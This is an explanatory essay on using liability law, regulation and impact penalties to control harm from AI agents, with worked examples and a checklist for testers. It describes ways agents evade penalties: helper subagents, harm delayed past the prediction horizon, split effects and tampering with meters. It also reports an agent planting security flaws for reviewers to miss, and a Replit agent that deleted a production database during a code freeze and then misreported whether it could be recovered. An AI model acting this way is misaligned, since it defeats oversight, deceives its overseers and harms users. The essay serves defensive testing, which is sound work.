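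If it takes both crates to block the exit, each robot caused the whole harm. Splitting the damages between the operators weakens both operators' incentives to prevent it. Suppose each operator can take a precaution that costs 5 dollars. The chance of a 100-dollar accident is 18% if neither takes it, 10% if one does and 2% if both do. Each precaution prevents 8 dollars of expected harm, so both are worthwhile. But if strict liability splits the damages equally, a precaution saves the operator who takes it only 4 dollars, so neither takes it. A negligence rule works better because if one operator is careful and the other is careless, the careless one owes the full 100 dollars. His expected liability is 10 dollars, so he spends 5 on the precaution instead. An impact penalty can also solve the problem if, like Segerson's ambient charge, it penalizes each robot for all the harm it could have prevented.

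Sometimes nobody can tell what caused the harm. Courts have traditionally held defendants liable only if they were more than 50% likely to have caused it. Suppose other causes produce a 100-dollar loss 12% of the time, and the operator's agent adds 10 percentage points, or 2 if the operator takes a precaution. Without the precaution, the agent causes 10 of every 22 losses, or about 45%, so the operator never pays and has no reason to take it. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they were responsible. The operator would then pay an average of 10 dollars without the precaution and 2 with it, which equals the average harm his agent causes. But to work out the proportion, the court has to know how dangerous the agent is.

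### When victims trace only a quarter of the harm

An injurer may escape liability because nobody can identify him or because a lawsuit costs more than the victim would gain. Suppose the residents can trace only one in four of the delivery robot's disturbances, each of which does 4 dollars of harm. If damages equal the harm, a trip costs the operator 1 dollar on average. The robot then makes nine trips an hour, for a net benefit of 13.50 dollars instead of 18. To correct this, the court divides the harm by the probability that the injurer pays:

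damages = harm / probability of paying = 4 / 0.25 = 16

Each trip now has a one-in-four chance of costing the operator 16 dollars, an average of 4 dollars per trip, and the robot makes six trips. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for proper deterrence, damages should normally exceed the harm if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Someone who dumps toxic waste at night should therefore pay more than the harm, but someone who causes an obvious accident should not. Charging extra for the obvious accident would lead the injurer to take too much care or give up an activity worth continuing.

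The same correction applies to an impact penalty. If the robot's noise meter registers one in four disturbances, λ should be 16 dollars per registered disturbance.

But the calculation assumes that the agent can't change the probability of detection. If the robot learned to avoid the meter and cut the detection rate to one in eight, it would save 2 dollars a trip with λ at 16, compared with 50 cents with λ at 4. Quadrupling the charge therefore also quadruples the gain from avoiding detection. A designer who suspects that an agent can avoid detection should spend money on better meters before raising λ.

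### Too little to lose

Liability also fails when the injurer can't pay. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs 5 dollars cuts the chance of a 100-dollar accident from 10% to 2%. An operator with only 30 dollars can lose no more than that, whatever the court decides.

| | Operator who can pay in full | Operator with 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 30 = 3 |
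| With the precaution | 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 | 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 5.60 |

The first operator takes the precaution and the second doesn't, although it would prevent the same amount of harm either way. Under strict liability, an operator gains from taking the precaution only if he has more than $62.50 at stake. Under negligence, the threshold is only $50, because taking the precaution frees him from all liability.

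Raising damages doesn't help if the operator has nothing more to lose, and it can leave a solvent operator unable to pay. Suppose he has 100 dollars, enough to cover the harm, but victims trace only a quarter of accidents. Damages would have to be 400 dollars to make up for the untraced accidents, but he can pay only 100. Without the precaution, he has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, so he expects to pay 0.10 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.50 dollars. The precaution costs 5 dollars, so he doesn't take it.

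A cap on the penalty affects an agent the way limited assets affect an operator. To keep training stable, designers sometimes clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. If the designer clips every loss at 30 points, an agent facing the same choice has an expected loss of 3 points without the precaution and 5.60 with it, so it skips the precaution, like the operator with 30 dollars.

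A tighter range makes things worse. Suppose the designer clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and the precaution and the accident arrive as separate losses. Each then counts as 1 point, so the agent loses 1.02 points on average if it takes the precaution and 0.10 if it doesn't. Raising λ has no effect, because clipping removes the increase. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would keep the numbers just as small without changing the agent's choice.

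Some deviation measures have a built-in maximum, such as 1 for unreachability. This can create the same problem as legal ceilings on damages, which, according to Shavell's survey, lead to too little care and too much activity.

Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that has to cover the full 100 dollars has a reason to charge careless operators more. But insurance may be hard to get. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) mentions that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to companies.

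### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A regulator could solve the problem of the operator with 30 dollars by requiring the precaution, but may not know where it is worthwhile. Suppose the precaution costs 5 dollars in half of all buildings and 12 dollars in the rest, and prevents 8 dollars of harm in each. Requiring it everywhere gains 3 dollars in each building in the first half and loses 4 dollars in each of the others, an average loss of 50 cents. Under full liability, operators take the precaution only where it costs 5 dollars, for an average gain of 1.50 dollars. But if no operator has more than 30 dollars, liability gains nothing, because none of them takes the precaution.

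Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run. The same considerations apply to a built-in impact penalty, which is like regulation because somebody sets it before any harm occurs.

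| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours a built-in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The operator knows the site better than the designer does | The designer has seen the same accidents in many places |
| Ability to pay | The operator can cover the worst likely accident | An accident could bankrupt him |
| Chance of a lawsuit | One victim has a large loss and knows who caused it | Many people have small losses, or nobody can identify the agent |
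| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Harm is frequent and easy to measure |

The built-in penalty should be the main way to control noise in the corridor, because the disturbance happens on every trip and nobody will sue over 4 dollars. Liability is more suitable if the robot damages a resident's piano, because the owner will notice, the robot's location will be in its log, and the designer is unlikely to have accounted for the price of a piano when setting the penalty. A software agent that could cause losses far beyond its operator's assets needs a penalty or a limit in advance, even if it is clear who was responsible.

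Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion paper by Shavell, assumes that regulators know too little about risks and that injurers sometimes escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under those assumptions, neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself, and using both is generally better. For an AI agent, this could mean a required minimum λ for common harms, with liability for the rest. The minimum would protect people from operators with few assets, and liability would give better-funded operators a reason to set λ higher.

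### Developers who expect no harm

Liability deters people only if they expect to cause harm. Guerreiro and colleagues study what happens when an AI developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In their model, the developer sells a system to households, and each user adds to a harm that everybody suffers. Nobody knows how serious the harm will be. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or only to a small group, which may reveal how serious the harm is. In the second, the developer decides whether to sell it to everyone or withdraw it.

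A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like strict liability, except that the state collects the money. It gives the developer the right incentives if he and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the likely harm. If he is more optimistic, he expects a smaller bill than the regulator does and releases the system too readily.

For example, suppose a system is worth $10 million but might do $100 million of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, while the developer, who will pay for any harm, thinks it is only 2%. A $3 million test would reveal whether the system will do the harm.

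| Expected result, in millions | By the regulator's estimate | By the developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Test, then release only if safe | 0.80 × 10 − 3 = 5 | 0.98 × 10 − 3 = 6.80 |

The developer releases the system at once, even though he is fully liable. A delivery operator with the same bias would soon learn from his monthly bills, but a developer who makes one large release may get his first bill when it's too late.

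The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can work, but the tax has to correct for the developer's beliefs, including those about what a test might reveal. The regulator usually can't observe these beliefs, and a developer who had to report them would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less tax.

They therefore recommend testing and approval. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise, it limits the first release to a set number of users and approves or withdraws the system based on the results. In the model, this produces the best outcome without the regulator having to know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer's assets are limited. If taxes can't exceed sales revenue, a tax on actual harm leads to too many releases even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected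 harm leads to the right final decision, but only after the system is tested on too many people.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The model evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, the "best" policy may delay or block a useful system. The taxes that fail charge a constant rate per licence. An appendix shows that confiscating the developer's revenue whenever he chose the wrong number of users would work as well as testing and approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), as revised in 2024, developers also chose how innovative to make their systems. Testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient result in that version, because developers could choose the wrong level of innovation. The 2026 model avoids this problem by starting with a finished system.

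Some developers limit their releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and intended to reveal risks before wider deployment. In the paper's model, developers who test voluntarily still tend to expose too many people, because they bear little of the harm.

As of May 2026, according to the same paper, the United States relied mainly on existing tort law, consumer protection and industry-specific enforcement after harm occurred. The European Union's AI Act bans some high-risk uses and provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies test systems before full deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues think the American approach suits risks that developers understand much better than regulators do, provided courts can enforce damages. The European approach is stronger when developers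 and regulators disagree about the risk, when developers couldn't pay for the harm, or when nobody could link the harm to a particular system.

### An agent that leaves its test

Suppose a developer tests a software agent on an imitation of a company's network. Because of a setup mistake, the agent reaches two real companies and deletes records, costing each company $60,000. The developer has included an impact penalty, but its deviation measure covers only the imitation network. The real losses don't lower the agent's reward, so no value of λ would have prevented them.

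Liability can still cover the two companies' losses because it doesn't require anyone to have included them in a formula. One company finds the developer's account in its logs and claims $60,000. The other blames a faulty disk and claims nothing. If victims typically trace half of such losses, the first company's damages should be $120,000. The company knows whom to sue, because the developer is also the deployer and the agent had no outside user. Under strict liability, it would have to show only that the agent deleted the records and that they would otherwise have survived. Under negligence, it would also have to show that the developer isolated the test less carefully than he should have.

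The prospect of a lawsuit would have prevented the accident only if the developer had enough to lose. Suppose checking the isolation costs $500 and would prevent an accident that otherwise happens in one test out of fifty. The expected harm is $2,400 a test, so the check is worthwhile. Even without the correction for untraced losses, a developer who can pay $60,000 expects damages of $1,200 a test and does the check. A developer with only $10,000 expects to lose $200 and skips it, so the check has to be a condition of running the test.

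## Testing a penalised agent before deployment

An agent trained with an impact penalty learns to keep the penalty low, and it may do so without causing less harm. Anyone who has to approve the agent therefore needs a second record of the harm, which isn't used to calculate the agent's reward. In the apartment building, residents could keep a diary of disturbances. The basic test is to run the robot with λ at zero and again at its intended value. If the penalty works, both the measured impact and the disturbances in the diary fall. If only the measured impact falls, the robot is lowering its penalty without disturbing residents less.

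Offsetting is one way to do that. The table lists five others, each with a counterpart in taxation or pollution control.

| How the agent lowers its bill | Economic counterpart | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts through a second agent | A firm moves its dirtiest work to a country without the tax | Put an idle machine within reach and record the harm from every machine | The agent's bill falls while the other machine does more harm |
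| It delays harm beyond the prediction | A mining company winds itself up before the clean-up bill arrives | Keep the environment running long after the task ends | Harm bunches just after the prediction ends |
| It splits a large effect into small ones | A depositor divides cash into sums too small for the bank to report | Cause the same damage by script, in one piece and in ten | The two bills differ |
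| It shifts harm to something unmeasured | A factory that pays for its smoke washes the soot into a river | Leave some known harms out of the penalty and record them separately | The unpriced harms rise with λ |
| It influences the measurement | Volkswagen's diesel software cut emissions fully only during official tests | Add a second meter that the agent cannot detect or reach | The meters disagree more as λ rises |

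### Acting through a second robot

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed an impact penalty with Levinstein, worked out how an agent could avoid such a penalty by building a helper. In his essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent in a grid world earns its task reward when it or another robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is a simple form of AUP with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so it applies to any change in how quickly the agent could get there. Parts for a second robot lie nearby. With a stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty in three moves.

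1. It assembles the second robot without legs. It could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the second robot to wait for two turns and then do as it pleases. The wait gives the agent time to head for the red button unhindered, so its abilities still haven't changed.
3. It attaches the legs and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the charge stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

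An inaction baseline prevents part of this. If the agent has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalised for losing that ability. Armstrong concludes that a helper lets an agent become more powerful than the penalty is supposed to allow, but not less powerful. He therefore thinks helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve its options.

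A designer could try to include the helper's abilities in the measure, but would first have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could also send a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. The agent may not need a helper. If it can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can pass close to the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

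In the apartment building, suppose the robot can load its parcels onto a cleaning cart that is just as noisy but carries no penalty. The cart makes ten trips an hour, the residents lose 40 dollars, and the robot's bill is zero. A meter that recorded all the noise in the corridor, whichever machine made it, would close this gap. A tester of a software agent should likewise count the effects of scripts the agent leaves running, jobs it schedules and requests it sends to other agents.

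### Harm after twelve minutes

The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested predicted the effects of their actions nine steps ahead. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty also covers predicted effects up to nine steps ahead, with each step lasting one minute. The penalty uses a stepwise baseline and measures deviation in dollars of harm. The robot has to get rid of an empty crate. It can carry the crate to a storeroom, drop it down the stairwell onto a resident's 20-dollar lamp, or put it on a slow conveyor that will tip it onto the same lamp twelve minutes later.

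| | Storeroom | Stairwell | Conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in lost deliveries | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual harm | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm within nine minutes | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Reward after the penalty | −6 | −20λ | −1 |

The robot drops the crate down the stairwell when there is no penalty and uses the conveyor at any λ above 0.05. No λ makes it go to the storeroom, so the lamp breaks in every case, and the penalty only adds a dollar of wasted effort. A designer who looked at the bill would see the measured harm fall from 20 dollars to zero.

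The robot isn't penalised later either. After three minutes, the fall comes within range of the prediction, but by then the stepwise baseline also has the crate on the conveyor. The lamp breaks whether the robot acts or not, so there is no difference to penalise. An inaction baseline would produce a penalty at that point, as long as the robot's shift hadn't ended.

A fifteen-minute prediction would also catch it, and the robot would then choose the storeroom for any λ above 0.30. But that prediction would miss the damage if the conveyor took sixteen minutes. The tester can therefore train one robot with a nine-minute prediction and another with a fifteen-minute prediction. If the first robot's harm occurs just after the ninth minute and the second's just after the fifteenth, the robots are timing their damage to escape the charge.

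AUP can miss the delay even when the prediction ends shortly before the fall, because it measures what the agent could still achieve. At that point, a robot with the goal of keeping the lamp intact could still catch the crate. Turner and colleagues' model-free agent failed the off-switch test for a similar reason.

### Splitting, shifting and tampering

An agent can lower its penalty by splitting an effect into parts when the charge for the whole is larger than the sum of the charges for the parts. If the measure ignores any change worth less than 50 cents, a robot that scratches a door 40 times, at 40 cents a scratch, does 16 dollars of damage and is charged nothing. A charge that rises with each trip has the same weakness if it resets too often. Under the earlier charge of x²/2, six trips in an hour cost 18 dollars, but if the meter resets every half hour, two sets of three trips cost 4.50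 dollars each, or 9 dollars in total. Relative reachability has the opposite fault, since each further broken vase adds less to the penalty than the last. A tester can find both faults before running the agent by calculating the penalty for some scripted damage and checking whether splitting the damage changes the total.

Harm that nobody has thought to measure is harder to test for, but a tester can simulate it by leaving some known harms out of the penalty. If the designer has listed ten kinds of disturbance, the tester can penalise five and only record the other five. If the unpenalised five rise when λ goes from 0 to 4, the robot is replacing penalised harm with unpenalised harm, and it will probably do the same with harms nobody has listed. The designer can penalise all ten when training the final version.

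Testing for tampering requires a meter the agent doesn't know about. If a robot has learned to creep past the known noise meter and then speed up, that meter will record little noise, but a hidden one will record the loud noise it makes afterwards. The agent's own reports can't replace the hidden meter, because an agent that can influence the known meter's readings can often influence its reports too.

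### Skill, λ and avoidance

Taxpayers hire an adviser when they expect to save more in tax than the adviser's fee, so a higher tax rate makes more schemes worth paying for. A more skilled adviser can save the same tax at a lower cost. An agent that can plan can work out for itself how to avoid an impact penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot can keep every trip off the meter by using awkward routes, which cost it 25 dollars an hour however many trips it makes. It would then make ten trips, worth 50 dollars, and keep 25 dollars. If it pays the charge instead, it keeps (10 − λ)²/2 dollars, which is 32 dollars when λ is 2 and 18 dollars when λ is 4. The robot therefore pays and makes eight trips when λ is 2, but avoids the meter and makes ten when λ is 4. Raising λ from 2 to its supposedly correct value of 4 increases the residents' harm from 32 dollars an hour to 40. The net benefit, including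 the cost of the awkward routes, falls from 16 dollars an hour to −15.

A more capable robot finds cheaper ways to avoid the meter, which limits how high the designer can set λ.

| Cost of avoiding the meter | Highest λ the robot will pay | Best net benefit without avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.53 | 18 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 17.43 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.40 |

In the last row, the penalty is almost useless, since the net benefit with no penalty at all is 10 dollars.

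Armstrong expects the same pattern with helpers. A large set of auxiliary goals puts many constraints on an agent trying to build one, but a capable agent has more possible actions and can satisfy more constraints at once. It also only needs to reduce its penalty below what it would otherwise incur, not to zero. Limiting what the agent can predict is a poor defence because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent has to predict side effects to minimise them. They argue that an agent with very accurate predictions needs an equally intelligent penalty.

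A test on a weak agent is a poor guide to how a strong one will behave, and the tester should try several values of λ above the intended one. If harm starts to rise while the measured impact keeps falling, λ is high enough that the agent gains by avoiding the penalty without reducing the harm.

### SafeLife

One reader of Armstrong's essay thought that environments larger than toy examples would need measures built around their particular features, while another replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. Much of the early evidence comes from SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

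Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took up that problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using SafeLife. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. No cell can appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close. Its task is either to build grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

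The grid worlds in the earlier AUP experiments had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so the researchers simplified the method. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each of the agent's observations into a single number, which became the reward for one auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

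The comparison agents included one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty and another that was penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state. For each task, the researchers generally drew four sets of eight environments and trained on each set five times.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | AUP's task reward, compared with no penalty |
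|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agent with the starting-state penalty did better than the AUP agent on side effects in the second and fourth tasks, where little changed on its own, but it earned less task reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward, because it was penalised mostly for changes it had not caused.

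These results show that a penalty can reduce side effects it doesn't specify, in an environment with far too many states to enumerate. The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers scored the agents in the same environments they had trained in. In a separate sweep of settings on the first task, the same version of AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although one version still reduced them without losing reward when every episode took place in a new environment. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

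SafeLife is a weaker test of avoidance because the agent could not build a helper or access the side-effect score. The agent could have stood still and passed a test that measured only harm, so a tester also has to set a minimum for task performance.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Language-model agents can do many of the things that the SafeLife agent could not, such as starting other programs or editing logs. Recent studies measure how often these agents make changes nobody requested, usually without penalising the agents for them.

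*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. A program replayed every change the model made, checked whether the task was complete, and counted changes not on the list. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and about half of those runs affected somebody outside the workspace.

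The study also found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of successful runs. The figure falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and any change counted as a violation. Models with similar success rates differed widely, so choosing a model by its success rate would miss this difference. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

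Testers can search for rare failures. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a system that makes small changes to harmless instructions, watches how a computer-using agent responds, and adjusts the wording until the agent does something harmful. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account turned on password logins for the whole system. In operating-system tasks, the search succeeded against Claude 4.5 Haiku from up to 72.5% of its starting points. That figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such harm, because the search keeps trying new wordings. Wordings that worked on one agent often worked on others.

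Testers also need a rule for what counts as a side effect. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts an outcome as a side effect if a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. For example, a task may require making a script executable, but it usually doesn't require letting every user of the computer rewrite the script.

The remedies in these studies are mostly instructions and training examples. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a confirmation policy in the prompt cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small models on examples of safe and efficient tool use. Also training them to suppress specific bad actions brought no further benefit. Their safer behaviour carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, so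 a test should include tools that were not in the agent's training.

Overman and Bayati applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents. Besides the MACHIAVELLI games, they tested it on 300 real software bugs. An agent wrote three patches for each bug, with high, medium and low effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and the penalty measured how far a patch's scores differed from those of the low-effort patch, the baseline.

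| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaws were deliberate sabotage, not side effects, so this is a useful test against an agent that tries to slip flawed work past its reviewers. The penalty met its 5% target but lost most of the benefit of the high-effort patches. It also required feedback after each choice on whether the patch was flawed, which a company would rarely have so soon.

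No deployed system is known to use an impact penalty. The list of authorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* could serve as a baseline for one, with each change outside the list adding to the penalty. But a simple count would penalise a stray internal comment as much as an email to the wrong customer. Once the count became part of the reward, testers would also need a different measure to check it against.

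### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on his social media posts, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) also reports Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

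The agent then wrote, incorrectly, that a rollback would not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself. A penalty based on the agent's description would have treated the loss as permanent. In another case, the same kind of error could make permanent damage look reversible, so a tester should inspect the database directly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation and the planning mode are limits rather than penalties. Limits suit this case because a coding agent in development has little legitimate reason to delete a live database, and its designer gains nothing by working out the right penalty weight λ for that deletion.

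### A checklist for testers

The tests that don't need the agent come first, because they are cheap and a penalty that fails them isn't worth training with.

1. List the harms that matter, decide which changes the task authorises, and set aside at least one measure of harm that the penalty will never use.
2. Feed scripted damage to the penalty. Vary its size, divide it into pieces, and delay it past the end of the prediction. Fix the measure if equal harms produce different bills.
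3. Run the agent with λ at zero to find out how much it achieves and how much harm it does without a penalty.
4. Run it at the intended λ. Reject the penalty if the separate measure of harm doesn't fall, or if the agent hardly does the task.
5. Keep recording after the task ends, for several times the length of the prediction.
6. Give the agent access to a second machine or program, and count the harm from both.
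7. Compare the penalty's meter with a hidden one, and check the harms left out of the penalty.
8. Raise λ in steps and watch for harm that starts to rise again.
9. Search for instructions and unfamiliar tools that make the agent fail, using copies of any system it could damage.
10. Repeat steps 3 to 9 whenever a more capable model replaces the one that passed.
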